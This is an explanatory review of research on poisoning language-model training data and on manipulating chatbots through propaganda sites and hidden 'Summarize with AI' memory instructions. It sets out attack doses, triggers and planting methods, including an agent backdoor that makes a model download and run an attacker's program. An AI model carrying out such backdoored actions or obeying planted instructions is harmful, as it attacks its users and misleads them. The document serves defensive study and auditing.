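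| Assumption | Chance per page | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.13% | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Ten times fewer pages have comments | 0.013% | 1.9 million | 6,300 |
| Text extraction or filtering lets through ten times less | 0.013% | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| Only pages that accept comments without an account | 0.03% | 820,000 | 6,300 |

The last row uses another count from the same paper. Of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without creating an account. The basic estimate treats all pages with comments as open to the attacker, so it overstates how many pages an attacker could use without registering on thousands of sites.

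The filters are the most uncertain factor, as tests on another kind of planted text show. Some website owners who object to AI training send crawlers to Poison Fountain, a service that generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran its text through three public filtering pipelines, which kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it. Replacing Graf and colleagues' 5.5% with the lowest of these rates would raise the number of pages from 190,000 to about 10 million, and using the highest would lower it to about 20,000. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues tested whole pages rather than comments, but it suggests that a tenfold error in this factor is quite possible.

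A low survival rate also doesn't mean that a filter recognises poison. The pipeline that kept 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text kept only 0.2% of ordinary crawled pages. For code, the one pipeline tested kept 93.6% of the service's output and 95.0% of real source files, although people who checked a sample of the planted code found defects in about two thirds of it. (That result assumes that somebody first uploads the code to a public repository, where the dataset's makers would look for it.)

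Graf and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get more planted comments through the filters by adapting the text. They had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had got through, but the survival rate didn't rise significantly. This makes sense if filtering depends mainly on the rest of the page, which the attacker can't change.

### Why advertisements fail

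Anyone can buy online advertisements to put text on other people's pages, but Common Crawl appears to miss that text. It saves pages without running their code, and the advertisements load only when a visitor's browser runs it. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. In 93% of the slots, they found only an empty placeholder.

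Some other crawlers run the code, so the researchers opened 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots then filled, but 76% of them showed the advertisement in a separate frame loaded from another website, which kept its words out of the page's own text. About 6% contained readable text, but this consisted of topic links generated by Google and stray code, with nothing from an advertiser.

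This rules out advertisements placed by automated exchanges, but not sponsored articles. The study left those out because the publisher approves them and an attacker would struggle to place many.

### What rewriting removes and keeps

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed the filters, added four kinds of poison, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

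Artificial-looking text almost disappeared. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and instructions repeated word for word in 1.0%. When the poison was a harmful answer linked to a trigger, the answer's content survived in 70.0% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Without its trigger, that text can't teach a model the intended backdoor. Plain claims that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3% of documents.

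If a developer rewrote the entire corpus this way, an attacker would have to try about 2.8 million pages to get 250 intact triggers into it, but only about 285,000 to get 250 plain claims into it. Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but a poor one against ordinary propaganda. The test used one model and one set of instructions, so another developer's rewriting could preserve more or less of the planted text.

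### What the study could not test

The estimate by Graf and colleagues makes the attack look easier than it is, for two reasons. They posted comments only on test sites that they ran themselves, since posting on real ones could have harmed the sites and their users. The estimate therefore leaves out spam filters, moderators and other defences that don't show up in a saved page. It also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already stored, whereas a real attacker would need the crawler to return after the comment went up and before anybody deleted it.

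The filtering results come from one open pipeline, Olmo 3's. Little is known about how the leading laboratories crawl and filter the web, and Zhang and colleagues note that companies don't publish what their commercial crawlers fetch or store. The probability would be almost zero at a laboratory that strips comments from every page, but it could be well above 0.13% at one that filters less strictly than Olmo 3's pipeline.

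Text that gets into Common Crawl may still not reach a training set. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, found nearly 10,000 pages from one Russian influence campaign in the archive. The group couldn't get a large Meta model to reproduce any of the text, but a model may well learn from a page without being able to reproduce it.

The evidence from real sites is all small in scale. Zhang and colleagues checked eight public sites that Reddit users had named as serving deliberately bad text to crawlers. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three of them in the first half of 2026, and nothing relevant from the other five. The developers of the tools that serve this text ran all three sites. Only 14 documents came from Poison Fountain. Most of the rest came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated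 pages, mainly to waste their time.

The researchers then searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. The two crawls they searched had stored 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze, and one of those pages was in the dataset, among more than 443 million other documents. When they rebuilt FineWeb's filters and ran archived maze pages through them, 3.0% passed, which predicts about one page in 36. The match gives some support to estimating a page's chance of reaching a training set stage by stage, though one page is too little evidence to test such an estimate closely.

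## Judging what poisoned data does to a model

To work, text planted in a training set has to change how the model behaves, and the change has to last through the training that turns the model into a product. How much text this takes depends on what the attacker wants. A few hundred documents in pretraining have been enough to make models print nonsense after a trigger. A similar amount can slant a model's answers about a company, but most of that effect disappears in later training. Getting a model to run a harmful command most of the time has taken hundreds of thousands of documents.

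### How a few documents can teach a rule

During training, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that came next had probability $p$, the usual measure of error is $-\log p$, and training pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. The push is therefore 99 times as strong for a token given a 1% chance as for one given a 99% chance. As a result, a model changes much more when trained on text it predicts poorly than on text it predicts well, and it predicts a planted pattern poorly until it has learned it.

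Clean text usually corrects odd patterns that a model learns from poisoned pages. If a few planted pages followed the word "Tuesday" with nonsense, millions of normal sentences about Tuesdays would teach the model to follow it with normal text. Backdoor experiments therefore often use a trigger that rarely occurs in ordinary text, so that clean pages don't undo what the planted ones teach.

The amount of clean text then matters less than one might expect. Each model in Pythia, a public family of models, went through 143,000 updates in pretraining. If someone scattered 250 planted documents through that data at random, nearly all would land in different updates, about 570 updates apart on average. Doubling the clean data would double the gaps, but the model would still train on planted documents in about 250 separate updates.

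Souly and colleagues suspect that the effect of poisoning depends mainly on how many successive updates include poisoned text. They trained a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they put more poisoned samples in each update, the model needed more samples in total to learn the switch. This fits their idea, which remains a hypothesis. In another test, four updates consisting entirely of poisoned text were enough.

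Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. When the researchers used only clean text for at least 1,700 more updates, the attack's success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but with only three mixtures to compare, they couldn't say which kinds of backdoor last longest.

### Garbled output on a trigger

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so earlier experiments mostly poisoned the cheaper stages that follow pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data and checked which effects survived the later stages. They trained models of five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, were poisoned.

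The researchers poisoned separate models with four aims: producing gibberish, repeating private text from the prompt, obeying harmful requests, and favouring a certain product or false fact. Poisoning had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and preference training for every aim except obeying harmful requests. Gibberish was the easiest to achieve. Poisoned models produced it for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, and behaved like clean models when the trigger was absent. The effect persisted at a poison rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens.

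Souly and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack on a larger scale in 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They trained each combination of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each, for a total of 72 models.

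The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 100 means that the model gave the average token about a 1% chance of coming next. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, because the text is noticeably damaged by that point. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough at any size.

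The timing supports this result. Charts published by Anthropic, the maker of Claude and one of the organisations behind the study, show the two largest models starting to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500. With 250 documents, perplexity rose less in the smallest model, by about 240 compared with 400 or more in the others, but this difference disappeared with 500.

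### A number of documents or a share of the data

All of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained saw the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether an attacker needs a certain number of documents or a certain share of the data. For a large corpus, the difference is considerable. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's data. To reach the same share of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix, an attacker would need

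$$250 \times \frac{5.9 \times 10^{12}}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 5{,}700 \text{ documents}.$$

At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, that would mean trying about 4.4 million pages instead of 190,000.

Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have made up for the extra clean text, so comparing models of different sizes doesn't settle the question. The runs on half and double the usual data kept model size fixed, and the number of poisoned documents still decided the outcome, but these runs cover only a fourfold range. In the Pythia experiments, the poison rate varied fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again followed the number of poisoned samples.

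Fine-tuning gave the same pattern over a wider range. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data, but a hundredfold increase in data clearly made little difference.

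The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if other things stay the same. The researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, to switch to German. When they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

Documents also vary in length. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, far more than a typical web comment. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee getting one page into the training data could make that page bigger. It isn't clear that one huge page would work as well as 250 separate ones, but the possibility is a good reason to compare tokens as well as documents.

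### False beliefs without a trigger

An attacker can also try to make a model repeat a false or slanted claim to anyone who asks about the subject. Such an attack could affect far more users than one that needs a trigger. But a training set normally contains other text on the subject, and some of it will contradict the planted claim.

Graf and colleagues tested this with three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on about 40 tokens per weight. The training data included short texts that praised one company over the other. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model without a preference would do so about 50% of the time.

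The largest model scored 52.5% without poison, 63.7% at a poison rate of 0.001% and 71.5% at 0.1%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. The largest model then scored 51.3% without poison, 53.6% at the low rate and 54.0% at the high rate, so the shift at the high rate fell from 19 points to less than 3. About 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the two largest. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a remaining shift of two or three points could be noise.

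In these results, the amount of poison is a better guide to its effect than its share of the training data, though clean text or model size seems to make some difference too. At a share of 0.01%, the 65-million-weight model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points before fine-tuning. At 0.001%, the 709-million-weight model was trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1. The share was ten times smaller, but the amount and the effect were similar. Another comparison fits less well: about 600,000 poisoned tokens moved the 150-million-weight model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11.2.

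False medical claims could do more damage than a preference for Citroën. Alber and colleagues at New York University tested the effect of such claims in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a public training dataset, and found a significantly greater risk of medical harm when misinformation made up 0.001% of the data. Standard tests of medical knowledge did not detect the poisoned models.

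Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that one million poisoned tokens out of 100 billion, in about 2,000 articles, increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that dose, and that in the wider experiment the models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the attack hadn't targeted. The 4.8% is an increase, but the 7% is the overall share of answers with errors, so it can't show the poison's effect without the clean model's error rate for comparison. The experiment measured harmful text rather than harm to patients.

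Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to generate. They held the poisoned share of the data at 0.001%, so 20 times more data needs 20 times more articles. If the attack depends on the number of articles instead of their share, 2,000 would still be enough. The gibberish experiments don't settle this, because a larger dataset normally contains more accurate medical text to contradict the false claims but rarely contains more text like the planted gibberish.

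### Harmful actions

The attack meant to make models obey harmful requests was the one that failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, even with 100 million poisoned tokens. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour, but they often produced incoherent text rather than useful answers to harmful questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the pattern. Safety training also works directly against this attack, because it consists largely of examples of the model refusing such requests.

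Souly and colleagues ran a small test of that kind of correction by training models with the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. This cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in the Pythia model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought it below 30%. The test favours the defender, since the corrective examples targeted exactly what the backdoor did. A developer can write such examples for harmful answers in general, but not for a strange behaviour that nobody has thought of.

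An attacker who can supply fine-tuning examples is in a stronger position. In the Llama experiments, one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, gave harmful answers to 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. But the order of the data matters. The attack's success rate fell nearly to zero when 100,000 clean examples followed the poisoned ones.

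The most serious result for pretraining comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. That would let the attacker do almost anything on the user's machine that the agent has permission to do.

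The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, with up to 0.1% poison. They then turned the models into agents through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all with clean data. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a user at that company might well type.

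With the everyday trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% with the rare trigger. These are averages over three training runs. In a single try, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. If every try with the rare trigger had the same independent chance of success, roughly 40% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so a small group of prompts must account for most of the successes. The 32-try rate is useful for assessing an attacker who gets many chances, but a user who wants to know the risk on one occasion needs the single-try rate.

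The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On prompts without a trigger, poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tries, and clean models never did.

The gap between the two triggers may come partly from the test prompts. The prompts for the everyday trigger were requests to set up a system, and some mentioned a remote setup script, so downloading and running a program was a natural response. For the rare trigger, the researchers removed download and installation requests from the test. The trigger-free tests they describe also leave out such requests, so those tests don't show how often a poisoned agent would run the command in response to a setup request that named a different company.

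How the poison was written also made a large difference. Most of the success came from ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact. Sample conversations that showed the behaviour achieved only 3.2% with the everyday trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. The researchers suggest that later training on clean conversations easily overwrites a learned response but doesn't correct something the model has learned as a fact.

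The amount of poisoned data was also very large. A rate of 0.1% means 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 of these short documents. At Graf and colleagues' estimated inclusion rate, an attacker relying on web comments would have to try commenting on more than 380 million pages.

### Similar doses, different outcomes

At lower poison rates, the studies can be compared directly, because each includes a test with about half a million poisoned tokens:

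$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000$$

$$0.0005\% \times 100 \text{ billion} = 500{,}000$$

$$0.001\% \times 52 \text{ billion} = 520{,}000$$

| Study | Aim | Poisoned tokens | When tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | After pretraining | Worked at every size up to 13 billion weights |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a rare trigger | 500,000 | After all post-training | 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, at 4 billion weights |
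| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company | 520,000 | Before and after fine-tuning | Shift of 11.2 points, then 2.3, at 1.3 billion weights |

Much of the difference comes from what each attack aims to do. Any nonsense counts as success in the gibberish test, whereas the agent has to produce one particular command, in a conversation format that did not appear in the poisoned documents. By contrast, Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor on text much like the text in which they had planted it.

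The training stage also matters, as the brand preference shows, but it can't explain everything. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning and preference training with one million poisoned tokens, only twice as many as in Hu and colleagues' test. The number of separate documents can't be the main reason either, because the 500,000 tokens for the agent came in 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment.

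The agent result at this dose is also fragile. It comes from one training run, and the command appeared in only 0.07% of single tries. With 32 tries per prompt, a dose 20 times larger produced the command slightly less often, on 0.8% of prompts, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. They also tried 250 documents in five runs with different sizes and triggers, and the final agents never issued the command. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because 250 of these shorter documents contain only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the dose in the gibberish experiment.

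### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. With the everyday trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack's success rate within 32 tries rose from 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for brand preferences, where fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models.

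Hu and colleagues trained every model in their main runs on the same clean data and the same poison, so only model size varied. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more data at a fixed poison rate, so the largest model's training data contained 20 times as much poison as the smallest's. That makes it more striking that the poison's effect faded more in the larger models.

The two results can both be true. Fine-tuning on conversations may change how a model compares companies in general without changing a rule it has learned about a particular file path. Larger models may be better both at adopting a new style of answer and at retaining a rule that the new training data doesn't cover. None of the experiments tests this explanation.

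The trends also cover different ranges of model size, and they conflict little where the ranges overlap. Most of the fading happened between 65 million and 709 million weights, and Hu and colleagues' smallest model had 600 million. From 709 million to 1.3 billion, the remaining effect grew slightly at all three doses in one format of planted text, and shrank slightly in two other formats at the one dose tested.

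Hu and colleagues' smaller experiments cast doubt on the trend they report. In single runs with the rare trigger, they gave each model 50,000 poisoned documents and increased the clean data with model size. The attack's success rate was 0.6% at 0.6 billion weights, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Even in the main runs, with the everyday trigger and the same amount of poison, results for the 1.7-billion-weight model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. With so much variation between runs, three sizes aren't enough to predict what happens in a model a hundred times larger.

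Other results don't settle how model size changes the effect of poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that size made little difference to attacks that make a model produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but saw no clear pattern for attacks with other aims. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned models to misbehave after a trigger, calling them "sleeper agents", and found that the backdoors survived safety training better in larger models. As Souly and colleagues point out, those backdoors didn't come from pretraining.

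### Claims built on the number 250

The 250-document result has spread widely, often without mention of its limits. Expert Insights' *It's Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* describes an attack that works on "even very large LLMs", but the largest model tested was well under half the size of Olmo 3's larger model.

In *AI safety*, an article for a law firm's readers, Whittaker repeats that 250 documents can create a backdoor regardless of model size or training data volume. The wording closely follows a summary by some members of Souly's team. The claim is true of the sizes they tested, but a reader could easily take it to cover every model. Anthropic is more careful in its account, saying it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

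InfoQ's *Anthropic Finds LLMs Can Be Poisoned Using Small Number of Documents* (2025) reports that attacks become easier as models scale up. The paper it covers argues this but does not measure it. Its reasoning is that larger training sets draw on more sources, which gives an attacker more places to plant text, while the number of documents needed stays about the same. That is plausible if developers expand their datasets by taking in more of the open web. If they instead add licensed books or repeat their best pages more often, the attacker may gain nothing.

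The evidence shows that 250 fairly long poisoned documents made models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger, when researchers tested them straight after pretraining. That is a good reason not to assume that a tiny share of poisoned data is harmless. It doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot give dangerous medical advice or attack its user's computer.

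### What remains untested in the largest models

None of these studies poisoned the pretraining of a model as large as the leading ones and followed the effect through to a finished product. Hu and colleagues expect such models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but say they lack the pretraining budget to confirm this. The amount of training data limits the studies as much as the number of weights does. Olmo 3's data mix has more than 180 tokens per weight of its larger model, compared with about 20 in most of Souly and colleagues' runs.

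Commercial training may also affect poison in ways these experiments didn't cover. Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how midtraining affects a backdoor. Their attack used one fixed command, and they didn't show that poisoned pretraining can make a coding agent add subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits, which could be harder to notice than a fixed command.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers of large models plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data, at several doses, and check which ones survive to the end of training. This could answer some of these questions without waiting for an attack, and it would add little to the cost because the developer would be training the model anyway.

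## Documented attempts to manipulate what chatbots say

When a public chatbot repeats a planted claim, the claim may have come from the model's weights, from a web page the chatbot fetched while answering, or from a note it saved in an earlier conversation. Only the first involves data poisoning. In most of the cases below where the source is clear, the claim came from a fetched web page.

### Tracing a planted claim to its source

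The most direct way to test whether a chatbot is getting a false claim from fetched pages or from its weights is to switch off web search and ask again. If the chatbot stops repeating the claim, it was probably relying on fetched pages. If it continues, the claim may be in the weights, but the answer could also be a guess or the result of a question that assumes the claim is true. A careful tester would therefore also ask about similar false claims that nobody has published, and would use a new account so that saved notes don't affect the answer.

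Timing also helps show whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it through a web search. Developers usually need months to collect data, train a model and release it, so a chatbot that repeats a claim within days of publication almost certainly found it through search. On 20 October 2026, a fake video appeared online that accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. By 2 November, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A claim that a chatbot repeats a year after publication is harder to trace, because it could have come from training data or from a search that found the old page.

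A link to a planted page is good evidence that the chatbot fetched the page, but a missing link is weak evidence that it did not. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, one of the two ways Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web produced no citations.

| Test | Claim from a fetched page | Claim from a saved note | Claim in the weights |
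|---|---|---|---|
| Search off, same account | Disappears | Stays | Stays |
| Search off, new account | Disappears | Disappears | Stays |
| Earliest appearance | Within days | As soon as the assistant saves the note | When a newly trained model comes out |

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them. For example, one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. Researchers who track the network inferred that it publishes for search engines and AI models rather than people. That is plausible, but the low traffic could also mean that the network tried to reach people and failed.

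Leaked documents give clearer evidence of such a plan at a different Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation of 73 of the documents. The agency wanted to build reference sites resembling Wikipedia, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany, to influence search engines and chatbots. It created at least three, which their hosting provider later blocked. The documents show what the agency intended, but not whether any chatbot's answers changed.

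NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the best-known audit of the Pravda network in March 2025. The AI Incident Database's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reproduces it in full. NewsGuard took 15 false claims the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.6% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.2% and gave no useful answer in 18.2%. NewsGuard counted a repeated claim as misinformation even if the chatbot added a warning.

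The audit shows that people could get popular chatbots to repeat the network's claims. It does not reliably show what an ordinary user would see, because a third of the prompts imitated someone trying to get a false answer, and some of these included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards.

The audit also doesn't establish that the network was usually the source of the false claims. The chatbots repeated false claims in 151 of 450 answers, but only 56 of the 450 linked to the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. Some of these came from the two chatbots, out of ten, that never gave sources. But the network copies its material from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claims on the original sites.

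NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gave a failure rate of 24% for the network's claims, counting non-responses as failures. Counted the same way, the March rate was 51.8%; the headline figure of 33.6% for that month excluded non-responses. The chatbots had therefore improved more than the headline figures suggest, provided that the questions were equally hard.

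### Why a second audit found so much less

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots in April 2025 and found much lower rates (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They asked 13 yes-or-no questions repeatedly from Britain and Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), and four of those used the link to support the false claim.

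The study's questions were milder than many of NewsGuard's. Five used NewsGuard's claims but asked about them neutrally, five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned well-covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. An answer counted against the chatbot only if it confirmed the claim. The study therefore supports the view that people who ask a plain question seldom get a false answer.

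The 5% rate is imprecise because the 416 answers come from only 13 questions. Each question accounts for 32 answers, so replacing one question could change the rate by up to 7.7 percentage points, which is more than the rate itself.

The researchers blame "data voids", which are subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered. None of the three questions on well-covered subjects produced a link to a Pravda site. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to a Pravda site, which is also evidence against the network being the main source of those answers.

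Data voids and manipulation can both contribute to the same false answer. An invented event starts out as a data void, because no reliable outlet reports something that hasn't happened. Anyone who publishes a false story benefits from this, whether or not they planned to. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk regardless of what other outlets have covered. Their argument about the network's strategy is reasonable, but users get the same false answer whether or not the network targeted the gap.

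### What the 2026 audits measured

Researchers published at least four more audits in 2026, and their results differ widely because they asked different questions.

GDI chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of these answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). Mistral's answers to the same question also varied, which a single test of each question would have missed. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village, it sometimes denied it, sometimes reported it as a Russian claim and sometimes stated it as fact.

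The think tank Demos tested how chatbots respond to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that, of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported or amplified the outlet's claims and 52% refuted them. *AI Manipulation*, a page by Miller, one of the Demos report's co-authors, describes the problem as manipulation of the live web that doesn't involve the model's training. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, objects that the test only shows chatbots repeating claims, and that Demos went too far in concluding that Russia had deliberately rigged websites for chatbots. The repetition rate alone doesn't show what the outlet intended.

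NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard that compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. The team asked six chatbots 30 questions about false claims from Russia, China and Iran, half of them worded as if the claim were true. The chatbots refuted the claims about three quarters of the time. They left a claim completely unchallenged less often than search engines did. A search engine counted as failing when the only relevant results on its first page repeated the claim. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is fair, but this doesn't affect the comparison between chatbots and search engines on the same questions.

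The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and to collect nearly 90,000 answers from five models, about three per question from each model. When the questions were about Kremlin narratives, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with those narratives. The rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

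| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims; a third of prompts sought misinformation | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 33.6% of 450 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions | Confirming the claim | 5% of 416 |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims, each asked two ways | Anything short of a full refutation | About 25% of 180 |
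| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% of 3,000 |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | About 70% of 256 |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Agreeing with the Kremlin narrative | Under 10% of answers |

Greene and Shapiro say earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small, but a small sample can push a rate either up or down. The choice of questions and the scoring rules probably explain more of the gap. FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, gives a higher figure than NewsGuard, with "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of responses. However, the main sources behind that figure include Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, and citing either doesn't make an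 answer false.

Greene and Shapiro's low rates are the best available guide to how often users encounter Kremlin propaganda. GDI's audit is more useful for judging what happens when a campaign invents an event that nobody else has covered. Neither study can show that the Pravda network changed any model's weights, because the answers may have come from search.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not reduce false answers much. GDI repeated part of its test on Claude with 191 sites removed from the search results. The number of answers matched to those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 without the block and 13 with it). In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A list of propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported Russian narratives, because mainstream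 sites carried such material too. This may explain why the block made little difference in GDI's test.

### Websites and buttons made for chatbots

Individuals try this too. The Ballot Brief is an election guide that one man built with AI to influence how chatbots answer questions about US elections. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests by *The Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used established voter guides, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. These figures measure the site's reach rather than its harm, since an answer that cites it may still be correct.

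Some companies try to influence what a chatbot remembers. Many web pages have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens a chatbot with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these buttons also carried hidden instructions to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An instruction that the chatbot saves can affect later, unrelated conversations.

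Microsoft identified over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, so companies do attempt this, but the count doesn't measure whether the attempts work. Measuring that would require comparing an assistant's recommendations before and after a user clicks the button.

### State media in the training data

There is also some evidence of propaganda in training data. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had stored about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The group expects these pages to skew the answers of future models, but it couldn't test this properly. It needed a large model that had only been pretrained, and the one it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data that ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

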